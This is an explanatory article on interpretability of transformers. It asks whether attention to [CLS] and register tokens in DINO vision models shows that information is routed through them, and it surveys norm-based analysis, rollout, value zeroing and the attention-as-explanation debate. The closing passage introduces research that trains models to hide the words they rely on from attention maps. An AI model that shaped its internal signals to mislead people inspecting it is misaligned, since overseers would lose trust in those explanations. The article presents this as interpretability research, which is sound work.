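# Attention to classification and register tokens as evidence of function in transformers

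## What are classification and register tokens, and what is their attention share?

A transformer is a neural network that updates a sequence of vectors, called tokens, layer by layer. Most tokens represent words or pieces of words in a language model, and small squares of an image in a vision transformer. Many transformers also have a few special tokens that don't represent any word or image region. The two important kinds in vision are the classification token, or [CLS], and register tokens. The final state of the [CLS] token serves as a summary of the whole image. Register tokens are extra learned tokens that take part in the computation, but the model normally discards their final states.

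Tokens exchange information through attention, which gives each token a set of weights over all the tokens in the sequence. Special tokens often receive a large share of that weight. If much of [CLS]'s attention goes to the registers, for example, researchers often infer that information the model uses must be passing through them. This interpretation, called functional routing, may be right or wrong in a given model. To judge it, one has to know how the weights are calculated.

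### From image to tokens

The standard design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patches if P is 14 and 196 if P is 16. The model flattens each patch's pixel values into a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix. The product is a patch token, a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size). This vector doesn't encode where the patch was in the image, so the model adds a learned position vector to it.

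At this point [CLS] joins the sequence. It starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, so any information it ends up with about a particular image must have come from other tokens. A classifier takes its final state as input. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the idea from BERT, an earlier language model.

### How a layer mixes tokens

Each layer has two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network (the MLP) processes every token separately. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the states of all tokens after layer $\ell-1$, the next layer computes

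$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which gives the numbers in each token's vector a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. MSA is multi-head self-attention. The terms after the plus signs are skip connections, which carry the token's previous state forward unchanged, so attention or the MLP only adds to it.

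The attention step itself goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. From each token's normalised state the model computes a query, a key and a value vector, using three learned matrices. For a given token i it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$ (long vectors would otherwise give very large products), and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers are the attention weights $a_{ij}$. The output for token i is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

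$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

A layer does this in several "heads" in parallel (12 in ViT-Base), each with its own matrices. It then joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.

*A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) describes a table of attention scores in which row i and column j pair the query of token i with the key of token j. Researchers say that token i "attends to" token j, although the value vector moves from j to i. "Attention from [CLS] to the registers" therefore refers to what [CLS] may receive from the registers. The information that the registers receive from the image depends on the registers' own rows.

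### The DINO models and how people test them

Much of the evidence about registers comes from DINO, a family of vision transformers that Meta trains without labels. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT with about a billion parameters and distilled it into smaller models by training them to reproduce its outputs. They wanted features, meaning the final token states, that work across many tasks without further training of the network. Features are called "frozen" when the user leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains only a small component on top.

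Features are usually tested with a linear probe, a linear classifier (or linear regression) that takes the frozen features as input. If a linear probe can tell cats from dogs, the features contain that distinction in a form that is easy to read out, but the network itself may not use it. For whole-image classification, the probe's input is usually [CLS]. Dense tasks, such as segmentation or matching points between two photographs, need an answer for each patch, so the input is the patch tokens. Changes in these scores are given in percentage points, so a rise in accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8% is half a point.

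### How registers arose

The first DINOv2 models had no registers, and *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced a flaw in them to a few unusual patch tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens ended with a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers were generally about ten times as long as their neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to occur where a patch looks much like the patches around it, such as in a uniform background. In attention maps, which show how strongly [CLS] attends to each patch, they appeared as bright specks in uninteresting parts of the image.

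Darcet and colleagues then tested what information these outlier tokens contained. A linear probe identified the position of an ordinary patch token 41.7% of the time, and that of an outlier 22.8% of the time. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but better for classifying the whole image from a single token. On a dataset of aircraft types, classification accuracy was 79.1% from one outlier, 17.1% from one ordinary patch token and 87.3% from [CLS]. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, where accuracy was 69.0% from an outlier and 65.8% from an ordinary patch token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to "store, process and retrieve global information".

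The probes are good evidence that the tokens store global information, but they don't show whether other tokens retrieve it, because a probe can find information in a token even if no other token uses it.

Darcet and colleagues added learned vectors, called registers, to the sequence next to [CLS], trained the model with them, and discarded them at the output. Burtsev and colleagues had already tried such memory tokens in machine translation in 2020. With registers added, the unusually large norms disappeared from the patch tokens and occurred only in the registers, which is decent evidence that the same behaviour had moved there. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, but Darcet and colleagues settled on four, which added less than 2% to the computation. In the DINOv2 model that they retrained for the comparison, ImageNet accuracy rose by half a point, and segmentation on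 the ADE20k dataset went from 46.6 to 47.9 (out of 100, for overlap between predicted and true regions). There was a much larger gain for an algorithm that uses the features to locate objects without any labels: its success rate on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. The same algorithm did slightly worse when registers were added to OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model but qualified two of them. Some models with fewer than 300 million parameters also have high-norm tokens, so size alone doesn't explain them. In DINOv2-L, some patch tokens receive a great deal of attention from [CLS] without having a high norm, so high attention and high norm, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as two signs of the same thing, don't always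 occur together. Why the outliers form is still an open question.

### Which models have registers now

Meta later released DINOv2 with registers in all four sizes and kept the registers in its successor, DINOv3, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues describe in *DINOv3* (2025). DINOv3 is still used, for example as a strong general-purpose baseline in *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images. The DINOv2 parameter counts below come from Facebook Research's code repository for the model, and the token counts are for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

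| Model | Patch width | Patch tokens | Registers | All tokens, with [CLS] | Main sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 14 pixels | 256 | 0 | 257 | S 21M, B 86M, L 300M, G 1.1B |
| DINOv2 with registers | 14 pixels | 256 | 4 | 261 | the same four |
| DINOv3 | 16 pixels | 196 | 4 | 201 | S 21M, B 86M, L 300M, and a 6.7B teacher |

Besides its patches, DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in several ways. It encodes position differently, its smaller versions learned from a much larger teacher, and the teacher's training included "Gram anchoring", a penalty that keeps the similarities between patch features close to those in an earlier checkpoint of the teacher. Any of these could cause a difference between DINOv3 and DINOv2 with registers.

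For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, Siméoni and colleagues compared short training runs with and without registers. Adding four registers removed the high-norm patches but barely changed the scores. ImageNet accuracy went from 86.4% to 86.6% and segmentation from 53.2 to 53.0, differences that could easily be noise. They nevertheless describe the registers' role as taking over the internal communication between the patches and [CLS]. *REDI* (2026), a method for thinning out DINOv3's patch tokens, likewise calls registers dedicated locations for internal computation. These descriptions present functional routing as fact, but the experiments behind them show where the high norms go and what a probe can decode, and don't measure communication.

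The model discards the registers at the end, so a register can influence the features only if other tokens attend to it in some layer. But it is difficult to infer an effect from that attention alone.

### Attention share

A single attention weight concerns one reader, one source and one head. To speak of registers as a group, researchers add up the weights. For a reader i and a group of source tokens G, in a layer with H heads, the attention share is

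$$S_{i \to G} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in G} a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

usually averaged again over many images. Because each token's weights sum to one in every head, its shares over all groups also sum to one.

A toy model has five tokens ([CLS], one register and three patches) and two heads, and [CLS] is the reader. The exponentials of its scores are 2, 4, 2, 1 and 1 in the first head, and 1, 1, 4, 2 and 2 in the second. They add up to 10 in each head, so the softmax divides each by 10.

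| Weight that [CLS] gives to | [CLS] | Register | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The register's share of [CLS] attention is 25%, compared with 60% for the patches combined and 15% for [CLS] itself. That is slightly above the 20% each token would get from an even split. The 25% figure is an average of two heads, one that gives the register a large share and one that gives it almost none. It also covers only attention from [CLS] in one layer. Calculating the share that the patches give to the register would require three more rows of weights, and the result could be quite different.

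In real models, attention can be far from evenly split. If [CLS] spread its attention evenly over DINOv3's 201 tokens, the four registers would get 2% of it. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports 29.1% in the last layer of the small model.

### Four claims

What it means depends on which of four claims one has in mind.

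- Other tokens send attention to the token.
- The token adds something to the output: its value vectors, once weighted, noticeably change the tokens that read them, and the change survives to the final features.
- The model needs the token to be present and to hold typical values (presence dependence).
- The model needs the particular values that the token holds for this image (content dependence).

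No item on this list guarantees the one below it. The output for a reader is a sum of weights times value vectors, so a large weight on a tiny vector adds very little, while a small weight on a long vector can add a lot. A token can also affect the output without adding anything itself, because it takes up weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. If we remove the register from the first head of the toy model, the weights on the other four tokens must again sum to one, so [CLS] and patch 1 go from 0.2 to 0.33 each, and the other two patches from 0.1 to 0.17. Those four tokens would then contribute more to every reader's output, even if the register's own value vector had been zero.

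A model can also depend on a token's presence without depending on its content. A register might add the same useful vector to every image. Removing it would then hurt performance, but replacing its state with one from a different image would not. A classifier that reads the final state of [CLS] works only if that state differs between images, but this doesn't show whether the patch tokens also depend on those differences. Nobody reads the final state of registers, so finding out whether the model depends on their presence or their content requires intervening on them.

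An attention share tests only the first of the four claims. It doesn't include value vectors, so it can't show how much a token adds. It also comes from the intact model, so it can't show what would happen if the token were missing or carried another image's values.

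## What does an attention weight leave out?

An attention layer adds a sum of vectors to each token, and the attention weight is only one of two factors in each term of that sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rearranged the sum so that every source token has its own term. For a vision transformer, with the skip connection included, token i leaves the attention step as

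$$z'_i = z_i + \sum_j \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij}\, f^{(h)}(x_j) + b, \qquad f^{(h)}(x) = \left(x W_V^{(h)} + b_V^{(h)}\right) W_O^{(h)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the attending token's previous state, $x_j$ is the state of source token j after layer normalisation, and $b$ is a constant vector, the same for every token. $f$ computes head h's value vector and multiplies it by $W_O^{(h)}$, that head's part of the output matrix. The attending token receives the result, scaled by the attention weight.

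### Value vectors

Suppose there is only one head, in which [CLS] gives 0.30 of its attention to the registers and 0.70 to the patches, and each group acts as a single source. The patches' projected value vector has norm 1.0, and the registers' vector points in the same direction.

| Norm of the registers' vector | Registers supply | Patches supply | Registers' part of the attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
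| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 8% |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 56% |

The attention share is 30% in every row, but it equals the registers' contribution only when the two norms are equal. Direction also matters. If the register vector of norm 3.0 pointed the opposite way, the two contributions would mostly cancel, leaving a vector of length 0.20 that percentage shares could not sensibly describe.

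Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring each source by the norm of its whole term, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. They applied this measure to BERT, which marks the end of each passage with a separator token, [SEP]. Clark and colleagues had already found that [SEP] attracts a large share of attention, although changing that share made no difference to BERT's predictions of missing words. On 992 Wikipedia extracts, Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] has small value vectors and contributes little despite its large weights. Its projected value vector also tended to be shorter when it received more attention. The rank correlation between attention weight and the vector's norm was −0.69 for [SEP], compared with −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.06 for ordinary words.

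Kobayashi and colleagues tested weights and norms in a translation model against existing human annotations of which German word corresponds to which English one. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight, or the one with the largest norm, and compared it with the annotation. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. Averaged over all layers, it was 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with norms. On this evidence, norms are clearly better than weights, but in most layers neither is a good guide to which words correspond.

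Vision models have both the short and the ordinary-length value vectors described in the table. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the largest DINOv2 model, some heavily attended tokens have value norms below a fifth of the usual size, while others have ordinary norms.

The high norms that Darcet and colleagues reported are norms of the token's state. They are a poor guide to the size of its value vector, because layer normalisation is applied to the state before the value vector is computed. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, looked at the highest-norm register in the largest DINOv2 model with registers. Its state had about ten times the norm of any other token's, mostly because of a few extreme dimensions, and layer normalisation scaled those dimensions down before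 attention used them.

The norm of a projected value vector measures only its length. Later layers may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so a short vector may affect them more than a long one.

### The skip connection

The first term of the formula, $z_i$, reaches the output without any attention weight. If the previous state of [CLS] has norm 5, the attention output in the first row of the table (0.76) makes up about 13% of the summed norms (5.76), and the registers' part makes up 1%. Saying that [CLS] "gives 30% of its attention to the registers" would be correct for this layer but misleading about how much the registers contribute to the output.

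Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the norm-based analysis to cover this term. BERT applies layer normalisation after adding the skip connection, so they needed a way to divide the normalised result among its sources. If $y$ is the sum of terms $y_j$, each term becomes

$$g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

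where $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of the whole sum, and $\gamma$ is the learned scale. Every term has the same divisor, so apart from a constant the pieces still add up exactly to the layer's output. They then calculated a mixing ratio: the norm of everything that came from other tokens, divided by that norm plus the norm of what came from the token itself.

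| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, and a skip connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Less than a fifth of a token's new state comes from other tokens in the full calculation, compared with nearly all of it when only the attention weights are counted. The small share fits BERT's training, in which most words are visible and the model mainly has to preserve them. For masked words, which BERT has to infer from context, the share was 19% to 30% in the middle and deep layers.

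These percentages don't carry over to DINO, because vision transformers normalise before attention, as in the formula at the start, and [CLS] has no patch of its own to preserve. But the skip connection still matters there. In DINOv2 models without registers, Lappe and Giese attribute a mismatch between [CLS] and the patches to the skip connection.

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object that the mixing ratio counts the whole skip vector as the token's own, although that vector already contains what the token gathered from others in earlier layers. This is a good objection to reading the ratio as the amount of context in a token. The ratio does describe what one layer adds, but a small addition can be the important part. In the first layer, [CLS] is still the same for every image, so the skip connection in the example would supply 87% of the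 summed norms but no information about the image. All of that information would come from the other 13%.

### Averaging over heads

Like the 25% in the toy model, a share of 0.30 can be the average of two very different heads, one that gives the registers 0.60 and one that gives them nothing. In DINOv2-L, Fesser and colleagues found that a single token dominates attention for nearly 80% of images in some heads and never does in others, so an average over heads can easily match none of them.

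Averaging over heads loses more information when the value vectors also differ between heads. Suppose the registers' projected value vector has norm 0.2 in the head that gives them a weight of 0.60, and norm 3.0 in the head that gives them zero weight. Their total contribution has norm 0.12. Multiplying the average weight (0.30) by the average norm (1.6) and the number of heads (2) gives 0.96, which is eight times too large. The norm-based analysis avoids this error by multiplying the weight and vector within each head, then adding the resulting vectors before taking the norm: $\lVert \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j) \rVert$. This also accounts for any cancellation between heads.

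*GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to decide how much each head in a vision transformer should count. This is more informative than a plain average of the heads, but each head's contribution to the map still consists of attention weights.

### Mixing in earlier layers

By the later layers, a patch token holds information from other patches as well as its own. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each token's state in BERT. A token's own word usually remained the largest single contributor, but its share fell steadily with depth as the context contributed more. Attention to a patch token in the last layer can therefore draw on information from elsewhere in the image. Registers are the extreme case because they start with no image content.

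Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix $W_\ell$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

An entry of $R$ sums the weights of all paths from an input token to a reader, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

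Suppose that in each of two layers, [CLS] gives 0.30 of its attention to a register and 0.70 to the patches. In the first layer, the register gives 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to the patches, and the patches attend only to each other. Rollout assigns 58.5% of the final [CLS] to the patches, 16.5% to the register and 25% to [CLS] itself. Six of the patches' 58.5 percentage points arrive through the register, and a map of last-layer attention would miss them. The register's 16.5% refers to its starting vector, which is the same for every image.

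The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow between an input token and the reader. The narrowest pipe limits a path, so long paths don't fade as they do in rollout. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for flow. *AtMan* (2023), a method that explains predictions by manipulating attention, left flow out of its comparisons because flow requires too much computation for large language models.

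To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token, recorded the fall in the probability of the correct answer, and compared these blank-out scores with the attention from [CLS]. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations were much weaker for DistilBERT, a larger model, on movie reviews (0.09, 0.13 and 0.14), where the comparison was with gradients instead of blank-out scores. Abnar and Zuidema warned that the methods rest on many simplifying assumptions.

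The equal split between attention and the skip connection is the easiest of these to fault. It corresponds to the 48.6% in the BERT table, where the measured value was about 20%. Changing the split in the two-layer example to 0.2 for attention and 0.8 for the skip connection cuts the patches' share from 58.5% to 26%, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody measured. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the MLP, and because it only multiplies and adds positive numbers, it can't represent contributions that cancel.

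Rollout is still in use, and recent papers differ on what it measures. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps the equal weights of 0.5 for attention and the residual connection, and takes as a premise that the attention matrices are the model's own functional routing pathway. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) more carefully states that "propagation" and "influence" refer to the rollout matrix, not to how the hidden states actually change. The mathematics supports the second position.

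### The rest of the layer, and value zeroing

Rollout and the norm-based analyses all stop before the MLP, which can enlarge a small difference in its input or remove a large one. Mohebbi and colleagues dealt with this by running the whole layer twice. In the second run they set the value vector of token j to zero in every head, but left all the queries and keys alone, so that the attention weights stay as they were. They then compared token i's two outputs, $\tilde{x}_i$ from the normal run and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ from the run without j's value vector:

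$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The value zeroing score reflects the value vectors and their directions, the skip connection, layer normalisation and the MLP, without assuming anything about their relative importance.

One test of value zeroing used sentences in which a cue word determines the correct form of another word, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with the verb masked. BERT gets 96% of these right before any extra training, so it must be using the cue. Raw attention identified the cue words less well than random scores did, while value zeroing identified them better than the other measures of mixing.

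The comparison with blank-out scores is less flattering to everyone. Here are the rank correlations in BERT after combining the layers with rollout:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weights and value vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, with skip connection and layer normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

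Value zeroing has the highest correlation of the four, but 0.31 is modest. Rollout of the plain weights, which reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, is no better than chance in BERT. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a strict replication, but it is a good reason not to assume rollout works in a model where nobody has checked it. In the third row, accounting for more of the layer made the norm-based measure worse. Mohebbi and colleagues attribute the measure's poor performance to its omission of the MLP.

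Value zeroing compares outputs by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so a token that only changes the output's length scores zero. For small changes, the score grows with the square of the angle, so a token that turns the output three times as far gets nine times the score. The method also works on one layer at a time, and combining the layers again relies on rollout. Mohebbi and colleagues tested it only on text, in BERT and two similar models. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later used it to trace which words language models rely on to form a target word.

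Fesser and colleagues avoid the problem of combining layers in vision transformers by zeroing or replacing the value vector of a heavily attended token and measuring the change in the final patch states, after all the remaining layers have run. This is a better test of what reaches the features than any of the layer-by-layer scores.

### The fixed total

An attention weight is relative to the other sources' weights, so it doesn't show how relevant a source was to the query. Softmax makes each reader's weights in a head sum to one, whatever the scores, and adding the same number to all of those scores leaves the weights unchanged. A head in which every source matches the query well can therefore have exactly the same weights as one in which every source matches badly.

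A register's share of attention can change even if the register doesn't. If the exponentials of the scores are 3 for the register and total 7 for the patches, the register gets 0.30. If another image lowers the patches' total to 2, the register gets 0.60, with the same query and the same register key. A high share may mean only that the patch keys matched the [CLS] query poorly, and a token with a near-zero value vector can receive that weight while adding almost nothing to the output.

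None of the repairs undoes this. They start from the weights after softmax and correct for what happens to them afterwards.

### Different weights, same output

Different attention weights can produce the same head output, even when the value vectors are the same. Suppose the value vectors are single numbers, with 2 for a register and 1 and 3 for two patches. Weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 produce an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. [CLS] therefore receives the same output whether the register gets 20% or 80% of the attention.

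Brunner and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation for long inputs. They stack the projected value vectors of all n tokens into a matrix $T$, so that the head's output is $AT$, where $A$ is the matrix of attention weights. The rank of $T$ can't exceed the length $d_v$ of a value vector. When there are more tokens than that, some rows of $T$ are combinations of others, and there are non-zero matrices $\tilde{A}$ for which

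$$\tilde{A}\,T = 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad (A + \tilde{A})\,T = A\,T$$

Each row of the new weights must sum to one, which removes one degree of freedom and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$. The weights must also stay positive, and they do if the changes are small enough. In a Base-sized DINOv3 model, with 201 tokens and value vectors of length 64, each row of weights could vary in at least 136 independent directions without changing the head's output.

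Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak in attention to [SEP] in the middle layers, which agrees with the small value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found using a different method. However, effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights remain a probability distribution. For inputs of up to 64 tokens in BERT, effective attention is identical to raw attention, so it doesn't correct for small value vectors.

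Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the proof. The alternative weights give the right output, but the model also has to be able to produce them from its queries and keys. The rank of the score matrix before softmax can't exceed the length of a key vector, and many of the alternatives may break that limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues claimed, though still not unique in general.

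For a given image, a trained model computes one definite set of weights. The proof shows only that other weights could also account for what the reader received. In the example with single numbers, the register's value is the average of the two patches' values, so weight could move from the register to the patches without affecting anything that follows.

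## What did the dispute over attention as explanation settle?

In 2019, researchers in language processing began arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's output if different weights can produce the same output. They mostly used models much simpler than transformers. In a typical one, a recurrent network (an LSTM) reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one state vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier turns the average into a prediction. People shaded each word by its attention weight and took the darkest words to be the reason for the prediction.

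### Other weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. The table gives the average agreement between the ranking of words by attention and the ranking by each other measure, as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Where there are two figures, each is for one of the two classes.

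| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | No LSTM, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Agreement is much better in the last column, where a small layer processes each word separately before attention, so no word's state contains information about the others. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM weakens agreement by mixing information between words before attention is applied, and this comparison is decent evidence that they are right.

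The low correlations are hard to interpret because neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth. The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes a later comparison, *Order in the Court* (Neely and colleagues, 2021), which found only slight agreement among attention and five other explanation methods. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods shouldn't be a criterion. However, Jain and Wallace's two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

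Their second test changed the attention weights and left the rest of the trained model alone. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model gave most weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling changed this by a median of 0.006, and the search found weights that emphasised "was" and still gave 0.01. Such alternatives existed for a large share of the texts. The main exception was texts about patients whom the model classified as diabetic, in which a few words are strong evidence and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

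The experiment shows that the prediction didn't require a large weight on "waste", and that nobody could work out the weights from the prediction. It doesn't show that "waste" contributed nothing in the original run, where its state vector was multiplied by a large weight and included in the average. The state for "was" may hold the same information, because the LSTM processes the whole review.

The measured effect of an intervention also depends on which output is used. A probability near 0 or 1 barely changes even when the underlying score changes noticeably. An intervention can change a DINO model's feature vectors without changing the class that a linear probe assigns.

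### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those inputs relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

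Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases in the main models, which attend to sentences, neither removal changed the decision. Removing the largest weight changed the decision, and removing the random one didn't, in only 8% to 12% of cases. Even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

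Removing a single attention weight may not change a model's decision, because several sentences may support the same answer. Serrano and Smith therefore ranked the weights in different ways and removed them one after another in each order until the decision changed. Ranking by attention took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that combined information from different words before attention, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. In models without this mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking, or better.

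This is stronger evidence than the search for alternatives against treating attention weights as a measure of importance, because a better ranking of the same inputs was available. It isn't evidence that the weights are meaningless. Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance, which seems about right.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without checking whether any trained model would produce them. An average film review has 179 words and the model predicts only one number from it, so alternatives are to be expected. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation among several.

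In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models whose attention was always uniform. The F1 score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one of the two news datasets. They dropped both news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

The principle is sensible for choosing datasets, but the test can't show what an existing model relies on. A model trained with uniform attention can learn another solution during training, while one trained with ordinary attention may still depend on that attention. The same limit applies to Siméoni and colleagues' training runs with and without registers. Their nearly equal scores suggest that a model can do without registers if it never had them.

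Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a whole new model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets the balance between them. One set of parameters now had to work for every text. On IMDB an adversary scored 0.906, as good as the original, with an average divergence in attention of 0.405 out of a possible 0.69. So alternative attention weights exist even under this stricter rule, but the per-text search had exaggerated how far attention can move without changing the predictions. Some variation is also normal, since retraining the ordinary model from a different random start changed the attention a good deal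 for patients without diabetes.

The last test was whether the weights pick out informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. The bottom row also gives the adversary's own score with its LSTM.

| Source of the weights | IMDB | Short film reviews | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
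| Uniform | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original LSTM | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |
| *Adversary's own score* | *0.905* | *0.815* | *0.690* | *0.938* |

Ordinary attention isn't arbitrary, since its weights help a network that has no access to context. But the IMDB column also supports the other side. The adversary scores 0.905 there, even though its weights perform worse than uniform ones in the network without context. Its LSTM must be carrying information from the informative words to the ones that receive attention. The test shows that ordinary attention tends to land on useful words, but not whether the original model's predictions depended on this.

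### Hiding words from the map

An adversary that uses different attention may also reach its answers differently, in which case both maps could be accurate. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, got around this by using tasks in which the model was known to need particular words. They added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\right)$$

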